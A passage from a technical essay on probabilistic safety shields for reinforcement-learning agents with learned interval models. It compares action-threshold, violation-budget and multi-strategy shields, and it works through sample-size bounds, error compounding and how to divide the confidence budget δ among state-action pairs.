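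Galesloot and colleagues ignore past risk to keep the problem tractable. Their shield is a fixed table of the actions permitted in each state. Their learning method works with policies that depend only on the current state, so it can use this table without modification. Tracking past risk would add a continuous variable to every state.

There is also a practical argument for using a threshold. A robot that operates for years has no natural end to its run, and it might use up a risk budget for the whole run in the first month, leaving only the safest actions from then on. A threshold applies anew in each state, regardless of the risk already taken. If every state has a permitted action, the robot always has some way to continue with a risk below θ. This may be the more useful property when a human operator closely supervises the system and can steer it to safety, but it doesn't limit how often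 the system will fail when left alone.

### When no action passes

In some states every action may exceed the threshold, either because scarce data make the intervals wide or because every action is too risky even when the transition probabilities are known exactly. Suppose an action leads to a narrow ledge with probability 0.1, and even the safest way off the ledge fails half the time. The ledge adds only 0.05 to the action's risk, so a shield with θ = 0.2 may well permit it. If the robot lands on the ledge, every action there has a risk of at least 0.5, which exceeds the threshold.

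Strictly speaking, no shield exists for such a threshold. Galesloot and colleagues use a fallback that permits the action whose probability is closest to the threshold, along with any others whose probabilities are within κ of that action's. They set κ between 0.01 and 0.05. With θ = 0.2 and κ = 0.05, if a state's three actions had worst-case risks of 0.28, 0.31 and 0.40, the fallback would permit the first two.

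A robot has to do something, so some rule of this kind is unavoidable. But Theorem 1 assumes that every state has an action below θ, so it no longer applies once the shield uses the fallback. The bound on the computed risks still holds because it depends only on the intervals. In the example, the designer could still claim with confidence 1 − δ that the true risk of each permitted action in that state is at most 0.31. An accurate report would therefore list the states that use the fallback and the highest risk it permits, instead of quoting θ for the whole model.

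### A budget for the whole run

The 2026 shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues enforces p itself. It adapts the risk budget that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues introduced for known models in 2025, which again starts at p. When the agent takes action a in state s with a remaining budget y, it assigns a new budget v(s′), no smaller than β(s′), to every possible next state. The difference is that the average of the new budgets must now stay within y even in the worst case:

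max over P of Σ P(s, a, s′) v(s′) ≤ y.

If the agent randomises between several actions, the average of the left-hand sides over its choices must stay within y. The environment then determines the next state s′, and the agent continues with the budget v(s′).

Suppose the robot on the walkway has a budget of 0.2. It must give the crash a budget of 1, which uses 0.10 of its own budget in the worst case. If it gives the goal a budget of 0, it can give the edge up to 0.33, because 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.33 ≈ 0.2. Its budget would then rise if it ended up at the edge, where it needs a larger one, and fall to 0 if it reached the goal.

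This budget permits less with intervals than with known probabilities. After 500 simulated crossings of each route, the Clopper-Pearson intervals had upper ends of about 0.039 for the short route and 0.019 for the long one. Suppose the robot has to pass two identical doorways in a row, without the option of waiting, and p = 0.05. With the true probabilities, taking the short route twice has a risk of 1 − 0.98², or about 0.04, which is within the bound. With the intervals, even a short route followed by a long one has a worst-case risk of 0.039 + 0.961 × 0.019, or about 0.057. Two long routes have a worst-case risk of about 0.038. The robot can therefore take the short route at the first doorway only about 60% of the time, and if it plans to take it that often, it has to take the long route at the second. With three doorways in a row, even taking the long route every time has a worst-case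 risk of about 0.056, so no shield exists for p = 0.05 until the engineers collect more samples.

One of the two parts of Theorem 1 in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues guarantees that the agent never gets stuck. The remaining budget is always at least β(s) and β is inductive, so some action always has a worst-case average of β that fits within the budget. This requires only that β is at most p in the starting state. The budget design therefore needs no fallback. For example, a robot on the ledge has a large budget because it had to set that budget aside before taking the action that led there.

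The other part is that every policy that obeys the shield keeps the violation probability at or below p, whatever distributions the adversary picks. The idea of the proof is short. Let Yₜ be the budget after t steps, and treat a run that has entered an unsafe state as staying there. The update rule limits the average of the next budget, even in the worst case, so the expected budget never increases. Since the budget in an unsafe state is always 1,

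Pr(unsafe by step t) ≤ E[Yₜ] ≤ Y₀ = p.

This holds for every t, so it also holds for an infinite run. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, as long as each one obeys the rule. The theorem therefore also covers policies that use the whole history, which the 2025 version did not cover.

Theorem 2 addresses the opposite error, blocking too much. For every policy that is safe throughout the interval model, there is a policy that obeys the shield and earns almost the same reward. The difference is zero if β is the exact worst-case risk. When the shield uses a simplified model, the theorem requires every history of that model to correspond to only one full history. A PAC-MAN model without the coins meets this condition if the player's moves determine which coins remain. If new coins appeared at random, a policy could take risks only when a coin was nearby, and a shield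 that doesn't track the coins could not verify that such a policy is safe.

This optimality is relative to the intervals. Taking the short route at both doorways is safe in the true environment but not in every model within the intervals, so the shield blocks it. Under Theorem 2, this doesn't count as a loss. A further theorem bounds the loss relative to the true environment, and that loss shrinks as the intervals narrow.

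Theorem 3 extends the safety guarantee to the unknown environment. If the true probabilities lie within the learned intervals, every policy that obeys the shield has a true violation probability of at most p. By the union bound, this condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ, so the shield guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that the violation probability is at most p.

The guarantee also applies during training, because an agent that is still learning has to obey the same shield. But it applies to each run separately, and the budget resets to p at the start of every run. If a robot trains for 1,000 runs with p = 0.05, the theorem allows up to 50 crashes on average.

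The budget makes the learning problem larger. The agent has to learn what to do at every combination of state and remaining budget, and also how to divide the budget among the next states. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that this may slow down learning.

### Whole-run bounds without memory

A shield can bound the risk of the whole run without keeping track of a budget. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for computing a multi-strategy, a table of the permitted actions in each state. The method chooses these actions so that the system meets its specification whichever of them the controller takes. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) extends the idea to interval MDPs. Its multi-strategy has the same format as the table of Galesloot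 and colleagues, but it satisfies the bound p for the whole run under every distribution within the intervals.

Permitting an action in one state can make an action in another state unacceptable, so the actions can't be decided on separately. Huynh and colleagues formulate the choice as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each state-action pair has a variable that is 1 if the table permits the action and 0 if it doesn't, and the program maximises the number of permitted pairs. For every permitted action, a constraint requires the value of the state to be at least the worst-case average value of the states that the action can lead to. The value of the starting state may not exceed p.

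The proof covers agents that follow a fixed rule with one action per state. The result also holds for agents that randomise or use their whole history, because in a finite model of this kind one of the fixed rules attains the highest violation probability that any agent can reach.

Computation time depends heavily on the structure of the model. An obstacle course with 113,036 states took 3.2 seconds with the faster of the two formulations. A vehicle navigation problem with 567 states took 43 minutes, probably because it offered more real choices that affected one another. The result for the vehicle problem permitted 97% of the available actions in states with a choice, compared with 33% for a single policy.

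The corridor with twenty doorways shows how the designs differ. The table assumes that the worst-case crash probability of each shortcut is 0.05.

| Design | Permitted behaviour | Highest total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Action threshold, θ = 0.06 | Every shortcut | 64% |
| Multi-strategy, p = 0.05 | The shortcut at one doorway, fixed in advance | 5% |
| Violation budget, p = 0.05 | One shortcut at a doorway of the agent's choice, or each shortcut about 5% of the time | 5% |

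The multi-strategy is limited to one doorway, which is fixed before the run begins. All twenty options have the same number of permitted pairs, so the optimisation doesn't favour the doorway where the shortcut saves the most time unless the designer weights the pairs differently. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe an earlier interval-based shield with a fixed set of permitted actions per state as sound but overly conservative. That criticism applies to the corridor, although a multi-strategy may be good enough when few states involve risk. The argument from tractability is therefore only partly right, because a shield without memory can still limit the risk of the whole run, but computing it requires solving a harder optimisation problem, and it blocks some safe behaviour.

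### What a shield can decide from a single run

Ideally, a shield would be safe and let every safe policy through unchanged. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary shields that allow some risk cannot, in general, do both, even if all the transition probabilities are known.

Their counterexample is a fork at which chance sends the agent left or right with probability 0.5 each. Each side offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and a policy is safe if it reaches an unsafe state with probability at most 0.5. A policy that chooses the fatal action on only one side is therefore safe, but one that chooses it on both sides always reaches an unsafe state. If the agent picks the fatal action on the left, whether to allow it depends on what the agent would have done on the right, which the shield can't tell from the current run.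 The shield can either permit the fatal action on both sides, which is unsafe, or block it on at least one side, which interferes with a safe policy.

This is consistent with Theorem 2 of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues because the two results concern different kinds of shield. With a violation budget, the agent has to divide its budget before the fork. It can give 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but it can't give 1 to both, because the average would exceed 0.5. By announcing the budgets, the agent commits to a limit on the side it doesn't reach. The violation-budget shield avoids the impossibility because it requires this information, which an ordinary shield that sees only the chosen actions doesn't get.

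Heck and colleagues examine what is possible without this information. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible on every branch it didn't reach. It permits the fatal action on both sides of the fork, so the total risk can reach 1. A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on those branches and blocks the action on both sides. Saturated shields fall between these extremes. They are safe, but permitting any additional policy would make them unsafe. At the fork, one saturated shield permits the fatal action only on the left and another only on the right. Heck and colleagues build their shields from logged behaviour, adding one choice at a time and keeping it only if the whole shield remains safe. The result depends on the order of the log, because an unimportant choice added early can use up the allowed risk and leave too little for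 a later one.

A shield must not add permitted actions in this way during a run. If it permitted the fatal action on the left once the agent arrived there, and did the same on the right in other runs, each version of the shield would be safe on its own, but the total risk would again be 1. Heck and colleagues therefore update their online shield only between episodes.

Their experiments confirm that local rules can fail badly. In a model of power management for a device with a limited battery, they tested an agent that ignored safety under a rule that compares each action with the safest one available. The rule permitted every action the agent chose, and the violation probability was 0.479, although the strictest bound was 0.01. A shield built from logged behaviour kept the probability at 0.01 and still permitted 79% of the actions. Memory sometimes made a large difference. In a small corridor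 with a bound of 0.1, a shield that used the history permitted 20% of the same agent's actions, compared with 2% for a shield without memory.

These shields require exact transition probabilities, so the numbers don't measure the effect of sampling error. But they show that replacing frequencies with intervals cannot fix a rule that doesn't limit risk over the whole run.

### Combining the two probabilities

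The bound on the chance that a newly built robot fails on its first run, which combines δ and p in a single figure, follows from separating two cases. Let G be the event that all the intervals are correct, and V the event that the run violates the specification. Then

Pr(V) = Pr(G) Pr(V | G) + Pr(not G) Pr(V | not G).

If the intervals are correct, a violation has a probability of at most p. If they aren't, the theorem gives no information, and the only safe assumption is a probability of 1. Hence

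Pr(V) ≤ Pr(G) p + (1 − Pr(G)).

The right-hand side is largest when Pr(G) is as small as possible, and Pr(G) is at least 1 − δ. The overall risk is therefore at most

(1 − δ)p + δ.

With p = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this gives the 14.5% in the doorway example. The true probability of a crash is usually lower, because a crash isn't certain when an interval fails to contain the true transition probability.

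For the action-threshold shield, substituting θ for p bounds only the risk of taking one permitted action and then following the safest behaviour. For a whole run of twenty choices with θ = 0.05, p must instead be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, which gives a bound of 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1, or about 68%.

A designer can also use the formula in reverse. To keep the overall risk at or below a target r, one chooses δ smaller than r and sets

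p = (r − δ)/(1 − δ).

For a target of 5%, an error probability of δ = 0.1 is too large whatever the value of p. With δ = 0.04, p would have to be about 0.01, which would block the short route even if its risk of 0.02 were known exactly. With δ = 0.01, p can be about 0.04. In the doorway example, reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 takes only about one and a half times as many samples for intervals of the same width, because δ appears only inside a logarithm in Hoeffding's formula. So it usually makes sense to choose a small δ and leave most of the permitted risk to p, where the agent can use it.

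## How many samples does it take before the shield permits useful actions?

A shield built on valid intervals needs no samples to be sound. Before the first trial, every interval runs from 0 to 1, so it must contain the true probability, and the shield blocks any action that could end in a crash. Ten crossings of the short route without a crash lower the upper end of its Clopper-Pearson interval only to 0.35, so the shield still blocks the route. More samples make the shield more permissive, but the guarantee holds with the same confidence after ten crossings as after a million. Brorholt and colleagues similarly describe their adaptive shield as possibly conservative at first and improving as the estimates become more precise.

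This assumes the agent has something safe to do in the meantime. The robot in the doorway can wait, but for a drone in mid-air, hovering also has unknown risks. No shield exists for the bound p until the intervals are narrow enough.

### Crossings needed in the doorway

The shield permits a route once the upper end of its crash interval is at most p. If the observed frequency equals the true crash probability P, Hoeffding's inequality requires

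N ≥ ln(2/δ_T) / (2(p − P)²).

Clopper-Pearson has no such formula, but one can find N by trying successive values until a crash probability of p would produce so few crashes with probability at most δ_T/2. The table uses p = 0.05 and δ_T = 0.025, as before. For Clopper-Pearson, the expected number of crashes is rounded to a whole number.

| Route | True risk | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
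| Short | 0.02 | 2,435 crossings | 252 crossings with 5 crashes |
| Long | 0.005 | 1,082 crossings | 86 crossings with no crashes |

Five crashes in 250 crossings would match the short route's true crash rate exactly, but the upper end of the interval would still be slightly above 0.05. When the observed rate equals the true rate, the shield therefore takes 300 crossings to permit the short route, as before.

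These figures assume a typical number of crashes. With 252 crossings of the short route, the shield permits the route only if there are at most five crashes, which happens in about 61% of datasets. With 600 crossings, the limit is 18 crashes, and the shield permits the route in about 96% of datasets. An engineer who can collect data only once should therefore plan for roughly twice the Clopper-Pearson figure in the table. With Hoeffding's inequality, a 95% chance of permitting the route requires about 3,250 crossings.

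The number of samples depends mainly on the gap between the true risk and the bound p. If p were 0.03 instead of 0.05, the gap for the short route would shrink from 0.03 to 0.01. Hoeffding would then require 21,911 crossings, nine times as many, and Clopper-Pearson about 1,450. If the true risk equalled p, the shield would permit the route in at most 1.25% of datasets at any sample size, because the upper end of a valid confidence interval rarely falls below the true value.

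A sequence of risky steps also reduces the gap. With three doorways in a row and p = 0.05, 500 crossings were too few for any shield to exist. The upper end of the interval for the long route has to fall from 0.019 to just under 0.017, which takes 572 crossings with three crashes.

### How errors add up over a run

For longer runs, a general bound on the effect of estimation errors is useful. The total variation distance between two distributions is half their L1 distance. For an action with two outcomes, it is the error in the crash probability. Let η be the largest total variation distance between the estimated and true transition distributions over all state-action pairs.

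When the same policy runs in the true environment and in the model, it picks the same action in both as long as the two runs are in the same state. Their random draws can then be matched so that the next states agree with probability at least 1 − η. By the union bound, the runs separate within T steps with probability at most Tη. If they don't separate, either both violate the specification or neither does, so the two violation probabilities over T steps differ by at most Tη. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this argument, known as coupling, in their 2026 paper.

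For a run of 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.01, η must be at most 0.0001. With δ_T = 0.025, Hoeffding's inequality then requires

N = ln 80 / (2 × 0.0001²),

or about 220 million samples for every pair with two outcomes. This brings the observed frequency within 0.0001 of the truth. A robust shield needs even more for the same precision, because the true probability may lie at one end of the interval while the adversary picks the other. The whole interval must then be only 0.0001 wide, which takes four times as many samples.

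Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, tighten this kind of bound. They show that each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − η of the overlap between the two environments' state distributions. The violation probabilities therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − η)^T. The bound is exact if the model never crashes and the true environment crashes with probability η at every step.

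The improvement is large when errors are large. With η = 0.01 and T = 200, the sharper bound is 0.87, while the simple bound is 2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. But if a designer needs a tolerance of 0.01, the two formulas nearly agree, and the sharper one saves only about 1% of the samples.

Lobel and Parr study errors in expected reward. The classic bound on these errors, the simulation lemma, grows with the square of the horizon because an early mistake can affect all later rewards. A run counts as a violation only once, so the bound for safety grows linearly. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls linear growth the best one can hope for in general from data on single transitions.

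### Why the worst case is often far too pessimistic

The figure of 220 million applies when every estimate is as uncertain as the frequency of heads in coin tosses, every error moves probability between a harmless state and a crash, and this happens at all 100 steps, a combination that is rare in real problems.

Estimating a crash probability near zero to within a given absolute error takes far fewer samples than estimating a probability near one half. Suppose that each of 100 steps has a true crash probability of 0.0002, for a total risk of about 0.02, and that the engineers want the computed risk to exceed the true risk by at most 0.01. The upper end of the confidence interval for each step can then be as high as about 0.0003. With Clopper-Pearson intervals, 150,000 samples with 30 crashes are enough, roughly 1,500 times fewer than the worst-case calculation requires.

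If the dangerous outcome never occurs in the samples, the calculation is even simpler. The upper end for one step is 1 − (δ_T/2)^(1/N), so over T such steps the worst-case risk is

1 − (δ_T/2)^(T/N).

For T = 100, keeping this below 0.01 takes about 43,600 samples. The number of samples needed now grows in proportion to T, whereas it grows with T² when Hoeffding's inequality is combined with the bound Tη.

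An estimation error also affects an action's risk only to the extent that the possible next states differ in risk. If β ranges from b to b′ among the next states, a total variation error of η changes the action's risk by at most η(b′ − b). On the raised walkway, the edge had a risk of 0.2 and the goal a risk of 0, so moving a probability of 0.1 from the goal to the edge adds 0.02 to the action's risk. Moving probability between two equally safe states doesn't change the risk.

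A uniform target for η wastes samples on parts of the model that hardly affect safety. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that it also doesn't guarantee the same precision in the final result.

### Runs without a fixed length

If a run has no time limit, the bound Tη is useless, but the expected time until the outcome is settled can replace T. Suppose a patrol robot finishes its round with probability 0.0099 per minute, crashes with probability 0.0001, and otherwise continues. A patrol lasts 100 minutes on average and ends in a crash with probability 0.01. If the crash probability is really 0.0002 per minute, the probability of a crash during the patrol rises to about 0.0198. This increase of 0.0098 is close to the error per minute multiplied by the average length, 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01.

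Now suppose the robot never finishes. Its violation probability is 0 if it can't crash, but jumps to 1 if it has any positive probability of crashing per minute. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) proves that this jump cannot happen between two models with the same graph. As their transition probabilities approach each other, the difference between their optimal probabilities of meeting a specification shrinks to zero. The result covers MDPs and a broad class of specifications that includes safety. It fails without a shared graph, even when the agent has no choices.

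For shields that must hold over infinite runs, an accurate graph can therefore be worth more than a large number of additional samples.

### How much reward the intervals can cost

Theorem 4 in the 2026 paper by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bounds the loss of reward relative to the true environment. It compares the best policy that obeys the shield with the best policy that is safe under the true probabilities. The theorem assumes that the learned intervals contain the truth and that the shield's simplified model meets the condition from Theorem 2. If the total reward of a run always lies between −B and B, and the intervals preserve the graph, the loss is at most

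2B × ( ε_β + ηH/(κ + ηH) ).

The term ε_β comes from using a list β whose values aren't exactly the smallest worst-case risks. If β exceeds the exact values by up to e, then ε_β = e/(e + p − β(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. Engineers can reduce this loss with more computation, without collecting more samples.

The other term comes from estimation error. Here η is the largest total variation distance between the true distribution of a state-action pair and any distribution within its intervals. H is an upper bound on the expected number of steps before the run either violates the specification or reaches a part of the model where a violation is impossible. κ is a safety margin: some policy has a violation probability of at most p − κ under every distribution the intervals allow.

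The proof constructs a policy that would be safe in the interval model. Start with the best policy that is safe in the true environment. By the coupling argument, its worst-case violation probability is at most p + ηH. To bring this down to p, the agent tosses a biased coin before the run. With probability r, it follows the policy with the safety margin for the entire run, and otherwise it follows the original policy. The mixture is safe if

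(1 − r)(p + ηH) + r(p − κ) ≤ p,

which is true for r = ηH/(κ + ηH). The two policies can differ in reward by at most 2B, so the mixture costs at most 2Br.

If the agent values later rewards less, the theorem offers a second bound that doesn't need H. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, multiplies the value of a reward for every step of delay. The agent follows the original policy for T steps and then switches to the safest policy in the interval model. This adds a third source of loss, γ^T, because the switch may sacrifice all later rewards. A larger T reduces this term but gives estimation errors longer to accumulate. With rewards between −Z and Z per step, the loss is at most

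(2Z/(1 − γ)) × ( ε_β + γ^T + (Tη + d)/(κ + Tη + d) ),

where d is the largest difference between the exact minimum risks in the interval model and in the true environment. The designer may use whichever T gives the smallest value.

These bounds show that the loss disappears as the intervals narrow, provided that the margin κ doesn't vanish too, but they are of little use for choosing a sample size. In the doorway after 500 crossings by each route, η is about 0.019 on the short route, H is 1, and the long route leaves a margin of 0.05 − 0.019 = 0.031. The estimation term is then 0.019/0.05, or 38%, although the actual loss on a single crossing is zero because the shield already permits both routes. Reducing the term to 1% would take about 480,000 crossings by each route.

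The bound is much worse when H is unknown. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a general formula,

H = n / p_min^n,

where n is the number of states, including any memory the specification adds, and p_min is the smallest probability that the intervals allow for any existing transition. The formula assumes that a run ends only after n unlikely transitions in a row. With ten states and p_min = 0.1, H is 10¹¹. With p_min = 0.01, it is 10²¹.

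For comparison, a robot in a corridor of ten cells advances with probability 0.9 per step, stays put with probability 0.1, and is safe at the end. The corridor's smallest transition probability is also 0.1, but the robot reaches the last cell after ten steps on average. If a designer used the general formula anyway, with κ = 0.05, lowering the estimation term to 50% would require η to be about 5 × 10⁻¹³, which takes on the order of 10²⁵ samples per pair. The discounted bound avoids H but still requires many samples. With γ = 0.99, T must be 459 to reduce γ^T to 1%. Reducing the estimation term to 1% as well, with κ = 0.05 and ignoring d, takes almost two trillion samples by Hoeffding's inequality.

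A better way to choose the number of samples is to guess the transition probabilities, simulate datasets of several sizes, and compute the shield for each. A bad guess may lead to a shield that blocks too many actions, but it doesn't weaken the safety guarantee as long as the engineers fix the number of samples before collecting the real data.

### Six test environments

Simulations by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also show how permissive their shields become. The required probability in the table is 1 − p, the lowest acceptable probability that a run has no violations.

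| Environment | Safety requirement | Required probability | States in the shield's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast setting at most 50 times | 0.5 | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, alternative | Keep a danger level at or below 20 | 0.5 | 2,222 |
| Colour Bomb gridworld | Never enter a bomb cell | 0.5 | 225 |
| Colour Bomb, timed rule | After a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay one more | 0.99 | 4,950 |
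| Pacman | Avoid the ghost | 0.95 | 4,624 |
| Slippery Pacman | Avoid the ghost | 0.5 | 4,624 |

In media streaming, the agent fills a buffer that holds 20 packets and loses one with probability 0.7 per step. The slow setting adds a packet with probability 0.1 and the fast setting with probability 0.9, and the agent loses a point whenever the buffer is empty. In the alternative variant, the fast setting raises the danger level with probability 0.8 and the slow setting with probability 0.4. In the 15-by-15 gridworld, the agent earns points by reaching coloured goals. Outside the medic cells, it slips and performs a different action 10% of the time. Pacman collects coins while a ghost chooses a direction towards him with probability 0.4. In the slippery variant, his own moves also go wrong 10% of the time.

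The experiments compared four shields. Two used the 2025 method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues for known models, one with the true probabilities and the other with the observed frequencies. The other two used Clopper-Pearson intervals with an overall confidence of 0.95, one with a known graph and the other with an unknown graph. Each state-action pair received between 10 and 20,000 samples. The agents then learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the results are averages over three random seeds. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues plot reward and safety against sample size but don't list exact values, so the direction of a difference is clearer than its size.

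With few samples, the interval-based shields earned less reward than the shield with the true model, and their runs were safe much more often than required. As the number of samples increased, their reward rose towards that of the true-model shield, while safety stayed above the requirement. The frequency-based shield often earned a high reward with far fewer samples, notably in Pacman, but it had the safety failures already described.

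In slippery Pacman, the smallest samples produced no interval-based shield, because even the safest policy had a worst-case risk above p. This can easily happen. Suppose the model has 50,000 transitions and an error probability of 0.05, so that δ_T is one in a million. Suppose also that a fatal outcome is possible at each of 100 steps but never occurs in the samples.

| Samples per pair | Upper end for one step | Worst-case risk over 100 steps |
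|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | almost 1 |
| 100 | 0.14 | almost 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.77 |
| 20,000 | 0.0007 | 0.07 |

In ordinary Pacman, a shield that knows the graph can identify many moves that cannot end on the ghost's square, whatever the probabilities are. Slips add possible outcomes to every move, so the shield can identify fewer harmless moves from the graph alone. This is probably one reason the slippery variant needs more data, even though it allows ten times as much risk.

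With an unknown graph, the shield also needs a minimum number of samples to rule out unseen transitions. Adding up the lower ends of the intervals took about 8,700 trials for the short route with p_min = 0.01 and δ_T = 0.001, but a more direct test would be cheaper. An action can have at most 1/p_min next states, and each stays unseen in N trials with probability at most (1 − p_min)^N. The chance of missing any of them is therefore at most

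(1 − p_min)^N / p_min.

This chance falls below 0.001 after 1,146 trials. The designer has to count it towards δ, but that is usually much less of a burden than running thousands of extra trials.

Some of the environments reveal little about estimation error. In the first media-streaming variant, each use of the fast setting raises the counter by exactly one, whatever happens to the buffer, so when the graph is known, the risk of each action doesn't depend on any estimated probability. Four of the six variants also permit violations in half of all runs, far more than most safety applications would allow.

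The rewards may also be lower than the interval-based shields permit. To simplify learning, the implementation restricts how the agent can divide its violation budget. It raises every next state's budget above its minimum by the same amount, up to a limit of 1, and uses the same budgets for all the actions the agent randomises between. A better division might earn more reward from the same data, so this restriction may explain some of the gap to the best possible policy.

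The gridworld has 225 cells and five actions, so 20,000 samples per cell-action pair add up to 22.5 million simulated steps. A physical robot taking one step per second would need about 260 days, not counting the time it takes to return to each cell. The timed rule requires no additional samples, because its memory follows known rules. In the alternative media-streaming variant, the danger level follows nearly the same probabilities in every state, but the method estimates them separately for each one. Engineers who knew this could pool the data, and ten samples per state would then give about 22,000 samples for each action.

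## How should the allowed error be divided among state-action pairs?

An equal split gives the interval for each state-action pair the same share of the error probability δ. A robot's model of a building, for example, may contain thousands of steps along empty hallways and a handful beside a stairwell, and each step would get the same share. This method is still the usual choice, and it requires knowing only the number of intervals. Even the tool in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026), which needs about 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art, divides δ equally over state-action pairs. Unequal shares are just as valid if they add up to at most δ.

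### What an equal split costs

If δ is divided equally among n transitions, the number of samples Hoeffding's inequality requires per state-action pair is proportional to ln(2n/δ). With δ = 0.1, this logarithm rises only from 4.4 to 18.2 as a model grows from four transitions to four million. The total number of samples grows far more, however δ is divided, because the larger model also has about a million times as many pairs to sample.

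The logarithm also limits how many samples a better split can save. If one of the four million intervals received all of δ, its logarithm would still be ln 20, or about 3.0. That pair would then need about a sixth of the samples it needs with an equal share, but no allowed error would be left for any other pair.

### The split that needs the fewest samples

Meggendorfer and colleagues leave unequal splits to future work. For Hoeffding intervals, a short calculation that doesn't come from their paper gives the best one. Suppose that each pair has two outcomes, that pair i needs a half-width of ε_i, and that engineers can sample any pair as often as they like. With a share δ_i, pair i takes

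N_i = ln(2/δ_i) / (2ε_i²)

samples. Raising δ_i slightly lowers N_i at a rate of 1/(2ε_i²δ_i). If this rate were higher for one pair than for another, the engineers could reduce the total by moving some error probability to the pair with the higher rate. At the minimum, all the rates are therefore equal, so δ_i must be proportional to 1/ε_i²:

δ_i = δ × (1/ε_i²) / Σ (1/ε_j²), summed over all pairs j.

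The pairs that need the most precision get the largest shares of the allowed error, because each unit of their logarithm requires the most samples. The table shows the effect for two pairs with δ = 0.1.

| | Equal split | Best split |
|---|---|---|
| Share for the pair with ε = 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.099 |
| Share for the pair with ε = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Samples of the first pair | 18,445 | 15,029 |
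| Samples of the second pair | 185 | 381 |
| Total | 18,630 | 15,410 |

The best split saves about 17%. In general, let w_i = δ_i/δ be the fraction of the budget that pair i receives under the best split. The total number of samples is then proportional to

ln(2/δ) − Σ w_i ln w_i.

The sum, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the fractions, which measures how evenly they are spread. An equal split replaces the entropy with ln n. The two are equal when all pairs need the same precision, and the entropy approaches zero when a single pair dominates. With 1,000 pairs and δ = 0.1, the saving therefore cannot exceed a factor of 3.3.

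Dividing δ unevenly usually reduces the number of samples only modestly. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 pairs need a half-width of 0.01 and the others need 0.1. Measuring all 1,000 pairs to within 0.01 would take 49.5 million samples. Measuring each pair only to its required half-width takes about 985,000 with an equal split of δ and about 824,000 with the best split. Choosing the right precision for each pair cuts the number of samples by a factor of 50, and dividing δ well cuts it by another factor of 1.2.

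Pairs that affect the computed risk more need more precise estimates. Let m_i be the expected number of times a run uses pair i, multiplied by the difference in β between its two outcomes. An error of ε_i then changes the computed risk by about m_i ε_i. The designer can keep the sum of these changes below a fixed amount with the fewest samples by making ε_i roughly proportional to 1/m_i^(1/3). If m_i is 1,000 times as large for one pair as for another, its interval should be ten times narrower, which is the ratio in the table, and its share of δ should be about 100 times as large.

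### Why the split has to come first

The union bound assumes that each interval's share of δ is fixed before anyone looks at the data. If engineers choose the shares afterwards, they can give a large share to an interval that looks favourable by chance.

Suppose ten gaps between shelves each have a true crash probability of 0.051, just above the bound p = 0.05. The engineers send the robot through each gap 45 times. If they decide beforehand to assign all of δ = 0.1 to the third gap, 45 crossings without a crash give an upper bound just under 0.05, and the shield permits that gap. This mistake happens about 9.5% of the time, within the permitted 10%. But if they wait for the results and assign all of δ to whichever gap had no crashes, then about 63% of the time the shield permits a gap that is too dangerous. To keep the total error within 10% while testing all ten gaps, they can give each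 an equal share of 0.01, but a gap then needs 90 crossings without a crash before the shield permits it.

Engineers can choose the shares from the graph, a guess at the probabilities, or an earlier robot's data. They can also choose them from a small pilot sample and compute the intervals only from new samples. The guarantee then holds whatever the pilot results, because the shares are fixed before the new samples arrive. Kueffner and colleagues propose "pre-sampling" of this kind as future work. The pilot is worthwhile only if it uses fewer samples than the better split saves. In the example with two pairs, the best split saves about 3,200 samples, so a pilot of 4,000 would increase the total number of samples needed.

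Designers can limit the harm from a bad guess by dividing half of δ equally among the pairs and the other half according to their guess. Every pair then gets at least half of what an equal split would give it. With 1,000 pairs and δ = 0.1, each pair needs at most 7% more samples than under the equal split. If the guess is right, this method keeps most of the benefit. In the example with 10 precise pairs, it needs about 837,000 samples in total.

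### Independence adds almost nothing

If errors in different pairs are independent, the designer can multiply probabilities instead of using the union bound. With 1,000 such pairs, one interval each and δ = 0.1, the permitted miss probability for each interval is

1 − 0.9^(1/1000) ≈ 0.000105,

compared with 0.0001 under the union bound. This reduces the number of samples by about 0.5%.

The gain is small because the union bound overcounts only datasets in which several intervals miss at once, and these are rare. With an error share of 0.0001 each, 1,000 independent intervals have a 9.5% chance of at least one miss, about half a percentage point below the union bound of 10%. The difference is even smaller for a smaller δ.

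The union bound is more wasteful when misses tend to occur together, as they do for the outcomes of a single pair. Kueffner and colleagues avoid it there by testing whole distributions. Before each trial, the method predicts the probabilities of the outcomes from the earlier trials. For any candidate distribution Q, it multiplies together the ratios

(predicted probability of the observed outcome) / (probability of that outcome under Q)

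for all the trials so far. If the product exceeds 1/δ_i, the method rejects Q. It rejects the true distribution with probability at most δ_i, so a single share covers all the outcomes of the pair, however many there are. The worst case for an action is the remaining distribution with the highest average β.

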